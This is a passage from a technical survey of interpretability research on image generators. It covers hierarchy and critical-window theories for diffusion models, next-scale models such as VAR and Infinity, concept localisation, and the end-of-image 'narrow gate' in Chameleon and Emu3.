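A hierarchy should also affect which changes occur together. In the four outcomes for ??12, the two hidden digits either both keep their original values or both change, because a single rule sets them both. A change higher in the tree can alter a much longer stretch of digits.

Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, turned this into a measurement. Let $\sigma_i$ be $+1$ if symbol $i$ changed and $-1$ if it did not. Let $C_{ij}$ be the covariance of $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ over repeated runs from the same original, averaged over many originals. The susceptibility is

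$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

If all the symbols change independently, $\chi$ is 1. If they change in separate blocks of four, always all together, it is 4.

The theory predicts that $\chi$ peaks at the noise level where the image loses its class. With little noise, only small parts change. Near this transition, symbols high in the tree change in some runs and not in others, and each change affects a large block. With still more noise, the changes become less coordinated. Exact inference on nine-level trees showed the predicted peak.

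For photographs, the team used another diffusion model trained on ImageNet, also without text. They divided each picture into 7 by 7 patches, described each patch by its activations in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, and used the size of the change in those activations in place of $\sigma_i$. Over 344 photographs with 128 regenerations each, the susceptibility peaked at 60 to 70% of the noising steps, where the regenerated pictures also lost their original class. A text model trained to fill in hidden words showed a similar peak, with changes correlated over 7 to 8 tokens.

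This test answers part of the objection about blurred colours. The team repeated it in theory on random fields whose power falls with frequency, as in natural images, but which have no hidden parts. The correlated regions in these fields kept growing until the picture was pure noise, with no earlier peak. The frequency argument for coarse-to-fine generation therefore does not predict the peak by itself. The team regards the frequency and hierarchical accounts as complementary, because the first describes pixels and the second describes meaning.

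Data with many separate classes but no parts might still produce a peak. If the class changes in a share $q$ of the runs and every patch changes with it, the variation that the patches share is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This is largest when $q$ is one half and nearly vanishes when almost every run changes class. If classes alone caused the peak, patches would change together regardless of the distance between them, but Sclocchi and colleagues found correlations that weakened with distance. That evidence is limited because a grid seven patches wide has few distances to compare, and CLIP's attention layers mix information between patches. Repeating the test on artificial pictures with many classes but no shared parts would show how much of the peak comes from the classes alone.

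### Critical windows

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, describe the same experiment with a theory that doesn't use a grammar. They treat the data as clusters and ask which cluster a regenerated sample will land in. If the noise is strong enough to blur brown cats into other cats but too weak to blur cats into dogs, regenerating a brown cat gives a random cat. The range of noise levels where this holds is the critical window for "cat".

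One of their examples has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a standard deviation of 1. The noising process is

$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;\epsilon$$

so the clusters move closer together while their spread stays the same. The two on the left are 200 apart, and that distance shrinks to 1 at $t = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$. The left and right pairs are 29,800 apart, and their distance shrinks to 1 only at $t \approx 10.3$. With an allowance for error, Li and Chen's formulas put the window at about 7.6 to 8.2. A point from −14,900 that is noised to this level and regenerated can land in either left cluster but almost never in a right one.

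Their proof covers clusters of a fairly general single-peaked shape and assumes a perfect denoiser. For clusters nested inside larger clusters, they prove that regenerated samples spread over ever larger groups at a sequence of noise levels. This is a hierarchy of kinds, like terriers among dogs, while the random hierarchy model describes parts within a whole. Both theories predict that the original class is lost suddenly as noise increases, so seeing this in photographs does not show which kind of hierarchy is responsible. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) also concerns kinds, and compares the noise levels of a diffusion model with the levels of Cobweb, a method that sorts examples into a tree of concepts.

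### Cars and portraits in Stable Diffusion 2.1

Li and Chen also tested a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars using a 500-step process, then noised them by 350 to 490 steps and regenerated them. They used CLIP to label each car's size as big, medium or small, its colour as bright, pale or black/white, and its setting as a city, a road or a field.

| Feature | Steps of noise over which agreement with the original fell | Size of the fall |
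|---|---|---|
| Background | 480 to 490 | 25% |
| Size | 470 to 490 | 15% |
| Colour | 450 to 470 | Less sharp |

Background and size survived more noise than colour did, so Li and Chen conclude that the model sets them first. In an ordinary run, all these noise levels fall within the first 10% of the steps. Yu and Lu found that previews from newer models had become recognisable slightly after that.

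The order is tentative because it comes from a single prompt, which already asked for a brightly coloured car in an empty street. CLIP also sorted gradual differences into only three bins. Li and Chen acknowledge that their theory does not handle features that vary gradually well, since an orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than it turns purple.

In a second test, they made 200 portraits of laboratory technicians with a 100-step process. Agreement on gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between 80 and 84 steps of noise, which suggests that gender is normally settled about a fifth of the way through a run. Sammani and colleagues, whose models included Stable Diffusion 2.1, found that a new prompt could still change a person's gender as late as the middle of the run. These results are compatible because the portrait test measures when the noisy latent contains enough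 information to preserve the gender, while prompt switching measures how long new text can override it.

Adding fresh noise may also make a feature seem to settle later than it does, because it can erase information that the latent in an actual run contains. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by restarting from latents saved during an actual run, also on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Li and Chen expect features to survive restarts from noisier points with that method.

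### One transition or several

Later work suggests that a single transition point is a simplification. In *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, Handke, Koulischer and Raya (2025) calculated how quickly uncertainty about the class falls as noise decreases. Most of the fall came at intermediate noise levels, but the timing differed considerably between classes. Averaging the curve over all of ImageNet's classes can hide these differences.

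The transition also has several definitions. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the time when a particular run becomes committed to a class from the time when the distribution of noisy data first develops distinct peaks. The second definition has two versions, which can give different times.

Achilli and colleagues (2026) use the first definition, and *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) builds on their framework. Two classes become indistinguishable when the average evidence for the correct one is no larger than its random variation from sample to sample. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), this rule also predicts a series of separate transition times for nested classes. *Blink of an eye* (2025) drops the requirement that clusters have a particular shape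 and extends critical windows to language models that write one token at a time, so sudden transitions are not limited to images or diffusion.

### What the experiment says about the network

Exact inference on the random grammar produces the loss of class, the crossing curves and the correlated blocks without a neural network. Any sufficiently good denoiser of such data should produce them too. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about structure in the data and how well a trained model has learned it. The ImageNet measurements use layers of ConvNeXt and CLIP, so they cannot show which blocks of the diffusion model represent parts and which represent wholes.

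Belief propagation works up the grammar's tree, then comes back down, reusing the upward results on the way. Sclocchi and colleagues note that a U-Net's shrinking half, enlarging half and skip connections have a similar arrangement. This similarity suggests where in a U-Net to look for the calculation. They also cite a proof by Mei (2024) that U-Nets can approximate it efficiently, but whether training leads a U-Net to do so is an open question. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) examines a related question, how many examples a diffusion model needs to learn such grammar rules by gradient descent, the usual training method.

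*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) links the transition to the noise level at which nearby positions no longer provide enough information for good denoising. If that is right, layers that carry information across the whole picture should matter most around that level.

A direct test would be to train a diffusion model on strings from a known grammar and probe each block for the symbols at each level. The experimenter would then change the activation for one part during generation. If the model represents the hierarchy, the digits belonging to that part should change together and the rest of the string should still follow the grammar. The same test would work on a diffusion transformer. Sclocchi and colleagues cite evidence that transformers can implement belief propagation, so a diffusion transformer may be able to carry out the calculation even without a U shape.

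## Image generators that work by scale or by token

Some image generators represent a picture as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and use a transformer trained to predict those tokens, instead of denoising. Researchers can still study the transformer block by block, but the other axis of the grid no longer consists of denoising steps. Its stages depend on the order in which the model predicts the tokens.

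| Design | Examples | One stage | What exists partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-scale | VAR, Infinity, Switti | All the tokens of one grid size | A complete but blurry picture |
| Masked-token | Muse | One round of filling in hidden tokens | Finished tokens scattered over the grid |
| Next-token | Chameleon, Emu3, Janus | One token | A finished top and an empty bottom |
| Language model joined to a denoiser | BAGEL | One denoising step | A noisy latent |

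### Next-scale prediction

VAR introduced next-scale prediction in 2024. Its encoder turns a training picture into a grid of features $F$, then splits the grid into maps $R_1, R_2, \dots$ of increasing size. *NSARM* (2025) gives the split as

$$R_k = \text{down}(F - F_{k-1}), \qquad F_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{up}(R_i)$$

where "down" shrinks a map to the size of scale $k$, "up" enlarges it to full size, and $F_0$ is zero. Each map therefore holds what the smaller maps have missed.

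Suppose a picture has a single row of four brightness values, 8, 6, 2 and 4. The first map is their average, 5. Subtracting it leaves 3, 1, −3 and −1, and averaging these in pairs gives the second map, 2 and −2. Together the two maps give 7, 7, 3 and 3, which is brighter on the left. Adding the third map, 1, −1, −1 and 1, restores the picture. Real models also round each map to the nearest available tokens, so later maps must also correct the rounding errors.

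To generate a picture, the transformer predicts all the tokens of one map at once, adds the map to the running sum, and moves on to the next size. *Switti* (Voronov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the transformer also needs to attend to the smaller maps, using a text-to-image model whose self-attention covers only the current scale. This model generated pictures about 21% faster than the usual design, with slightly better quality. *MVAR* (2025) reports that attention in VAR goes mainly to the neighbouring scale. The running sum evidently carries most of what the next stage needs, much as the latent does in a diffusion model.

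### Which scales settle colour, content and style

In *A Training-Free Style-aligned Image Generation with Scale-wise Autoregressive Model*, Park, Gim and colleagues (2025) studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity, an open text-to-image model, over its 12 scales. For 400 pictures, they decoded the running sum after each scale and compared the result with the finished picture. The overall colours were largely in place after two scales. Style and content developed together from scale 3 to scale 7 and were stable by about scale 8.

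They then tried to give a set of pictures a common style by copying features from the first picture into the others. They scored style by how similar the pictures' DINO activations were, and content by how well each picture matched its own prompt according to CLIP.

| Changes, added one after another | Style similarity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | 0.298 |
| Copy the features at scales 1 and 2 | 0.368 | 0.294 |
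| Blend in 40% of the features at scale 3 | 0.397 | 0.292 |
| Blend the self-attention values at scales 3 to 7 | 0.551 | 0.282 |

Copying the coarsest two scales made the pictures more alike with almost no loss of content, which supports the finding about colour. The middle scales are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues describe scale 3 as pivotal for object placement and style, but they report that blending at any other scale up to 7 works about equally well. When they blended the self-attention values at a constant strength, style similarity rose to 0.929 and the match with the prompt fell to 0.223. The pictures had become nearly identical, so the style score partly measures shared content, and the experiment does not separate style from objects at these scales.

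*FasterVAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also decodes Infinity's running sum, and labels each scale by the side length of its grid. Similarity to the finished picture, measured by CLIP and DINO, levelled off at the 16 by 16 grid, while LPIPS and DISTS, two measures of visual difference, levelled off only at 32 by 32. The paper concludes that meaning settles before structure. That depends on what "structure" means, because LPIPS and DISTS are sensitive to texture, which a 16 by 16 grid cannot hold. Their later levelling-off probably reflects missing detail more than an unsettled layout. *FasterVAR* also uses DINO to measure meaning, whereas the previous study used it to measure style.

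In a more informative test, they removed the prompt from a chosen scale onwards. The CLIP score hardly changed if they kept the prompt until the 20 by 20 grid, but GenEval, which tests for requested objects, stayed near its maximum only if they kept it until the 40 by 40 grid. Using CLIP alone would therefore have placed the end of the prompt's influence much too early.

In Switti, the prompt also has less influence at later scales. Changing it for the last two scales had little effect on what the picture showed, while changing it midway blended the two prompts. Voronov and colleagues also added slight noise to the features before rounding them to tokens. About 80% of the tokens changed, but the decoded pictures looked the same. Many of the tokens at the finest scales must therefore be close to arbitrary, and a probe trained to predict them exactly would be fitting differences that viewers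 can't see.

These experiments share a weakness with prompt switching in diffusion models, because a change at a coarse scale passes through more stages than a change at a fine scale. Changing one coarse token is also a much larger intervention than changing one fine token, since a token on a 4 by 4 grid covers as much of the picture as 256 tokens on a 64 by 64 grid.

### Locating a concept by layer, scale and position

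In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the 8-billion-parameter version of Infinity. They measured how much the tokens for a concept, such as "the Batman", contribute through cross-attention at each layer, scale and grid position, using much the same measure as Zarei and colleagues used for diffusion transformers. They averaged the scores over many prompts and selected the top 5% of these combinations of layer, scale and position. They could then swap in the text of a neutral prompt at those locations, such as "a person walking in a snowy forest", or fine-tune the network there.

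A test on 500 prompts compared the top 5% with the bottom 5% and a random 5%, using CLIP to score both the concept and the background.

| Places changed | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The score clearly identifies places that matter for the concept. An exhaustive search over whole layer-scale blocks did only slightly better, lowering the match to 0.182. The damage to the background in the random control is puzzling, because the neutral prompt describes the same background and swapping it in at random places should do little harm. Fine-tuning might explain the damage. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang and colleagues attribute the 0.185 to fine-tuning, but they describe the experiment in the table only as an intervention.

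Swapping text also had side effects, so the claim that it leaves everything else intact is too strong. Using it to suppress nudity cut the number of detections over 4,703 prompts from 211 to 55, but raised FID on ordinary captions from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning the selected places instead left 75 detections and an FID of 29.9.

The top 5% was stable across random seeds and prompts. For four concepts, sets from different seeds overlapped by 89.6% on average (intersection over union), and sets from different prompts by 83.7%. Sets for different concepts overlapped by 4.4%, barely more than the 2.6% expected of two random sets of that size. This is good evidence that the measurement is repeatable. Also reporting the overlap separately for layers, scales and positions would make it better evidence about the network, because a concept that usually appears in the middle of the picture will give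 stable positions for that reason alone.

The paper also states that the first two scales intercept 94.7% of the concept signal, but it gives no breakdown to support the figure. Layer may be a better guide than scale for choosing where to fine-tune. Choosing by layer alone left 96 nudity detections, compared with 159 when choosing by scale alone, and also gave better pictures for ordinary captions. The two choices may have changed different shares of the network, so the comparison is only suggestive.

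### Masked-token models

Muse, which Google researchers published in 2023, starts with a grid of hidden image tokens. In each round the transformer predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps those it assigns the highest probability, and hides the rest again. Show-o, a model that interprets and generates images, uses masked-token prediction for images and next-token prediction for text, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026).

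An early round therefore finishes some positions, including their fine detail, and leaves others blank. The procedure doesn't require broad shapes to come first, and there is little evidence on which rounds settle layout or style. A prompt-switching test would also have to be interpreted differently here, because the new prompt could change only the tokens that are still hidden, whereas in a diffusion model the whole latent can still change.

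### Models that read and draw pictures

Chameleon uses one token vocabulary for text and images and predicts one token at a time. It generates a picture row by row from the top, so later tokens represent lower parts of the picture. Finding that the first quarter of the tokens determines the sky would therefore be weak evidence of the order in which the model plans a scene.

Janus also generates pictures by next-token prediction, but it uses continuous features from the vision encoder SigLIP to interpret pictures and discrete tokens to generate them (*Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models*, 2026). BAGEL generates pictures by denoising a latent. It has separate weights for understanding and generation, which share self-attention over one sequence (*G$^2$TR*, 2026). *Twins* (2026) points out that BAGEL has to re-encode a picture it has generated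 before it can interpret it. A feature for "dog" found while such a model processes a photograph may therefore play no part when the model generates a picture of a dog.

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied how information passes from an image to the text that follows it. They compared Chameleon and Emu3, both trained from scratch on text and images, with four models built on existing language models: LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In Chameleon and Emu3, a large share of the text's attention to the image went to the token that marks the end of the image. In the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, this share was 40 to 50% in layers 2 to 6.

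High attention to a token did not always mean that the token contained information about the picture. The last token of the picture received even more attention in Chameleon's deeper layers, between 66 and 86%, but its activations contained almost no information about what the picture showed. The end-of-image token did contain this information. Its activations were more similar across pictures of the same ImageNet class than those of the other heavily attended tokens.

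To test whether the models rely on this token, the team stopped the text from attending to it, and separately stopped the text from attending to all other image tokens. They then scored the models' captions for MS-COCO pictures and answers to VQAv2 questions.

| Model and task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
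| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Chameleon depends heavily on the single token, while LLaVA does not. Emu3 is in between, because the other image tokens mattered more for questions. The paper's text, however, describes Emu3 as following Chameleon's pattern throughout.

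Serra and colleagues also replaced the token's activation with one from a picture of a different animal, then asked the model to complete "This animal is a". The new animal became more likely than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but the replacement had no measurable effect in LLaVA. Copying an activation this way gives stronger evidence than blocking, as it does in diffusion models.

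The cause of the gate is less clear, but the team suggests three possible factors: training from scratch, the need to output images, and image tokens that describe local texture. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Janus and VILA-U can also generate images but have no such gate, so that ability alone does not explain it. The architecture does not force a model to use the gate either. After fine-tuning with the end-of-image token hidden, the model did nearly as well without the token as with it.

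None of this shows how these models generate images. Image tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the end-of-image token that follows them cannot help compose the picture. The equivalent experiment for image generation would block the image tokens' attention to one prompt token at a time and check whether a single token at the end of the prompt carries most of the meaning, much as CLIP's end-of-sentence tokens do in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

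There is also some evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from generating images to understanding them. Fan and colleagues improved UniWorld-V1's answers to spatial questions by using activations from its generator. When they repeated the experiment on OmniGen2, the gain over matched training shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5. The generators' activations contain useful spatial information, but how much it can help the part of the model that interprets images seems to vary a lot.

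### Hierarchy by design and hierarchy found

Next-scale models are built to work from coarse to fine. A one-token map can set an average colour but cannot place a dog on the left, so colour was almost bound to come before layout in Infinity. The format of the training data requires this order, and any network that learned the task would show it. The order is therefore not evidence of what a network would learn without that constraint.

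*Next Visual Granularity Generation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchy that follows the content of each picture more closely. Its encoder turns a 256 by 256 picture into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 positions. An algorithm pairs the most similar positions, then keeps pairing the most similar groups until one group covers the picture. Reversing this order gives nine stages, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 groups. At each stage after the first, a small model draws a map of the groups and a larger one chooses a token for each group. Every stage uses the full grid, so a group can have any outline.

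The model, trained on ImageNet classes without text prompts, had a slightly better FID than VAR at three model sizes: 3.03 against 3.30, 2.44 against 2.57, and 2.06 against 2.09. Users can also reuse a map, for instance to generate a rabbit from the outline of a wallaby.

The groups do not correspond to objects and parts. Each split divides a group into equal halves, so a bird that fills a tenth of the picture cannot have its own group at the first split. Similarity is also a poor guide to parts, since a white paw may be grouped with snow. The generator sometimes departs from the map too. Wang and colleagues show it merging separate regions into one chimpanzee and dividing a single region into several ostriches. This is slight evidence that the generator has learned something about objects that the imposed grouping does not contain.

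Noise also imposes part of the order in which diffusion models build an image, because it hides fine detail first. But their training does not specify any grouping of parts into objects, so evidence of such grouping in their activations would reveal more about what the network has learned than the order does.

Next-scale models could still provide such evidence. Their training fixes what each scale must output but not what each block does within a scale, so researchers could probe a single scale, block by block, for objects and their parts. They could also train the same transformer to predict the same tokens in a random order and probe it again. If its activations still grouped parts into objects, the coarse-to-fine format could not be the reason for the grouping.
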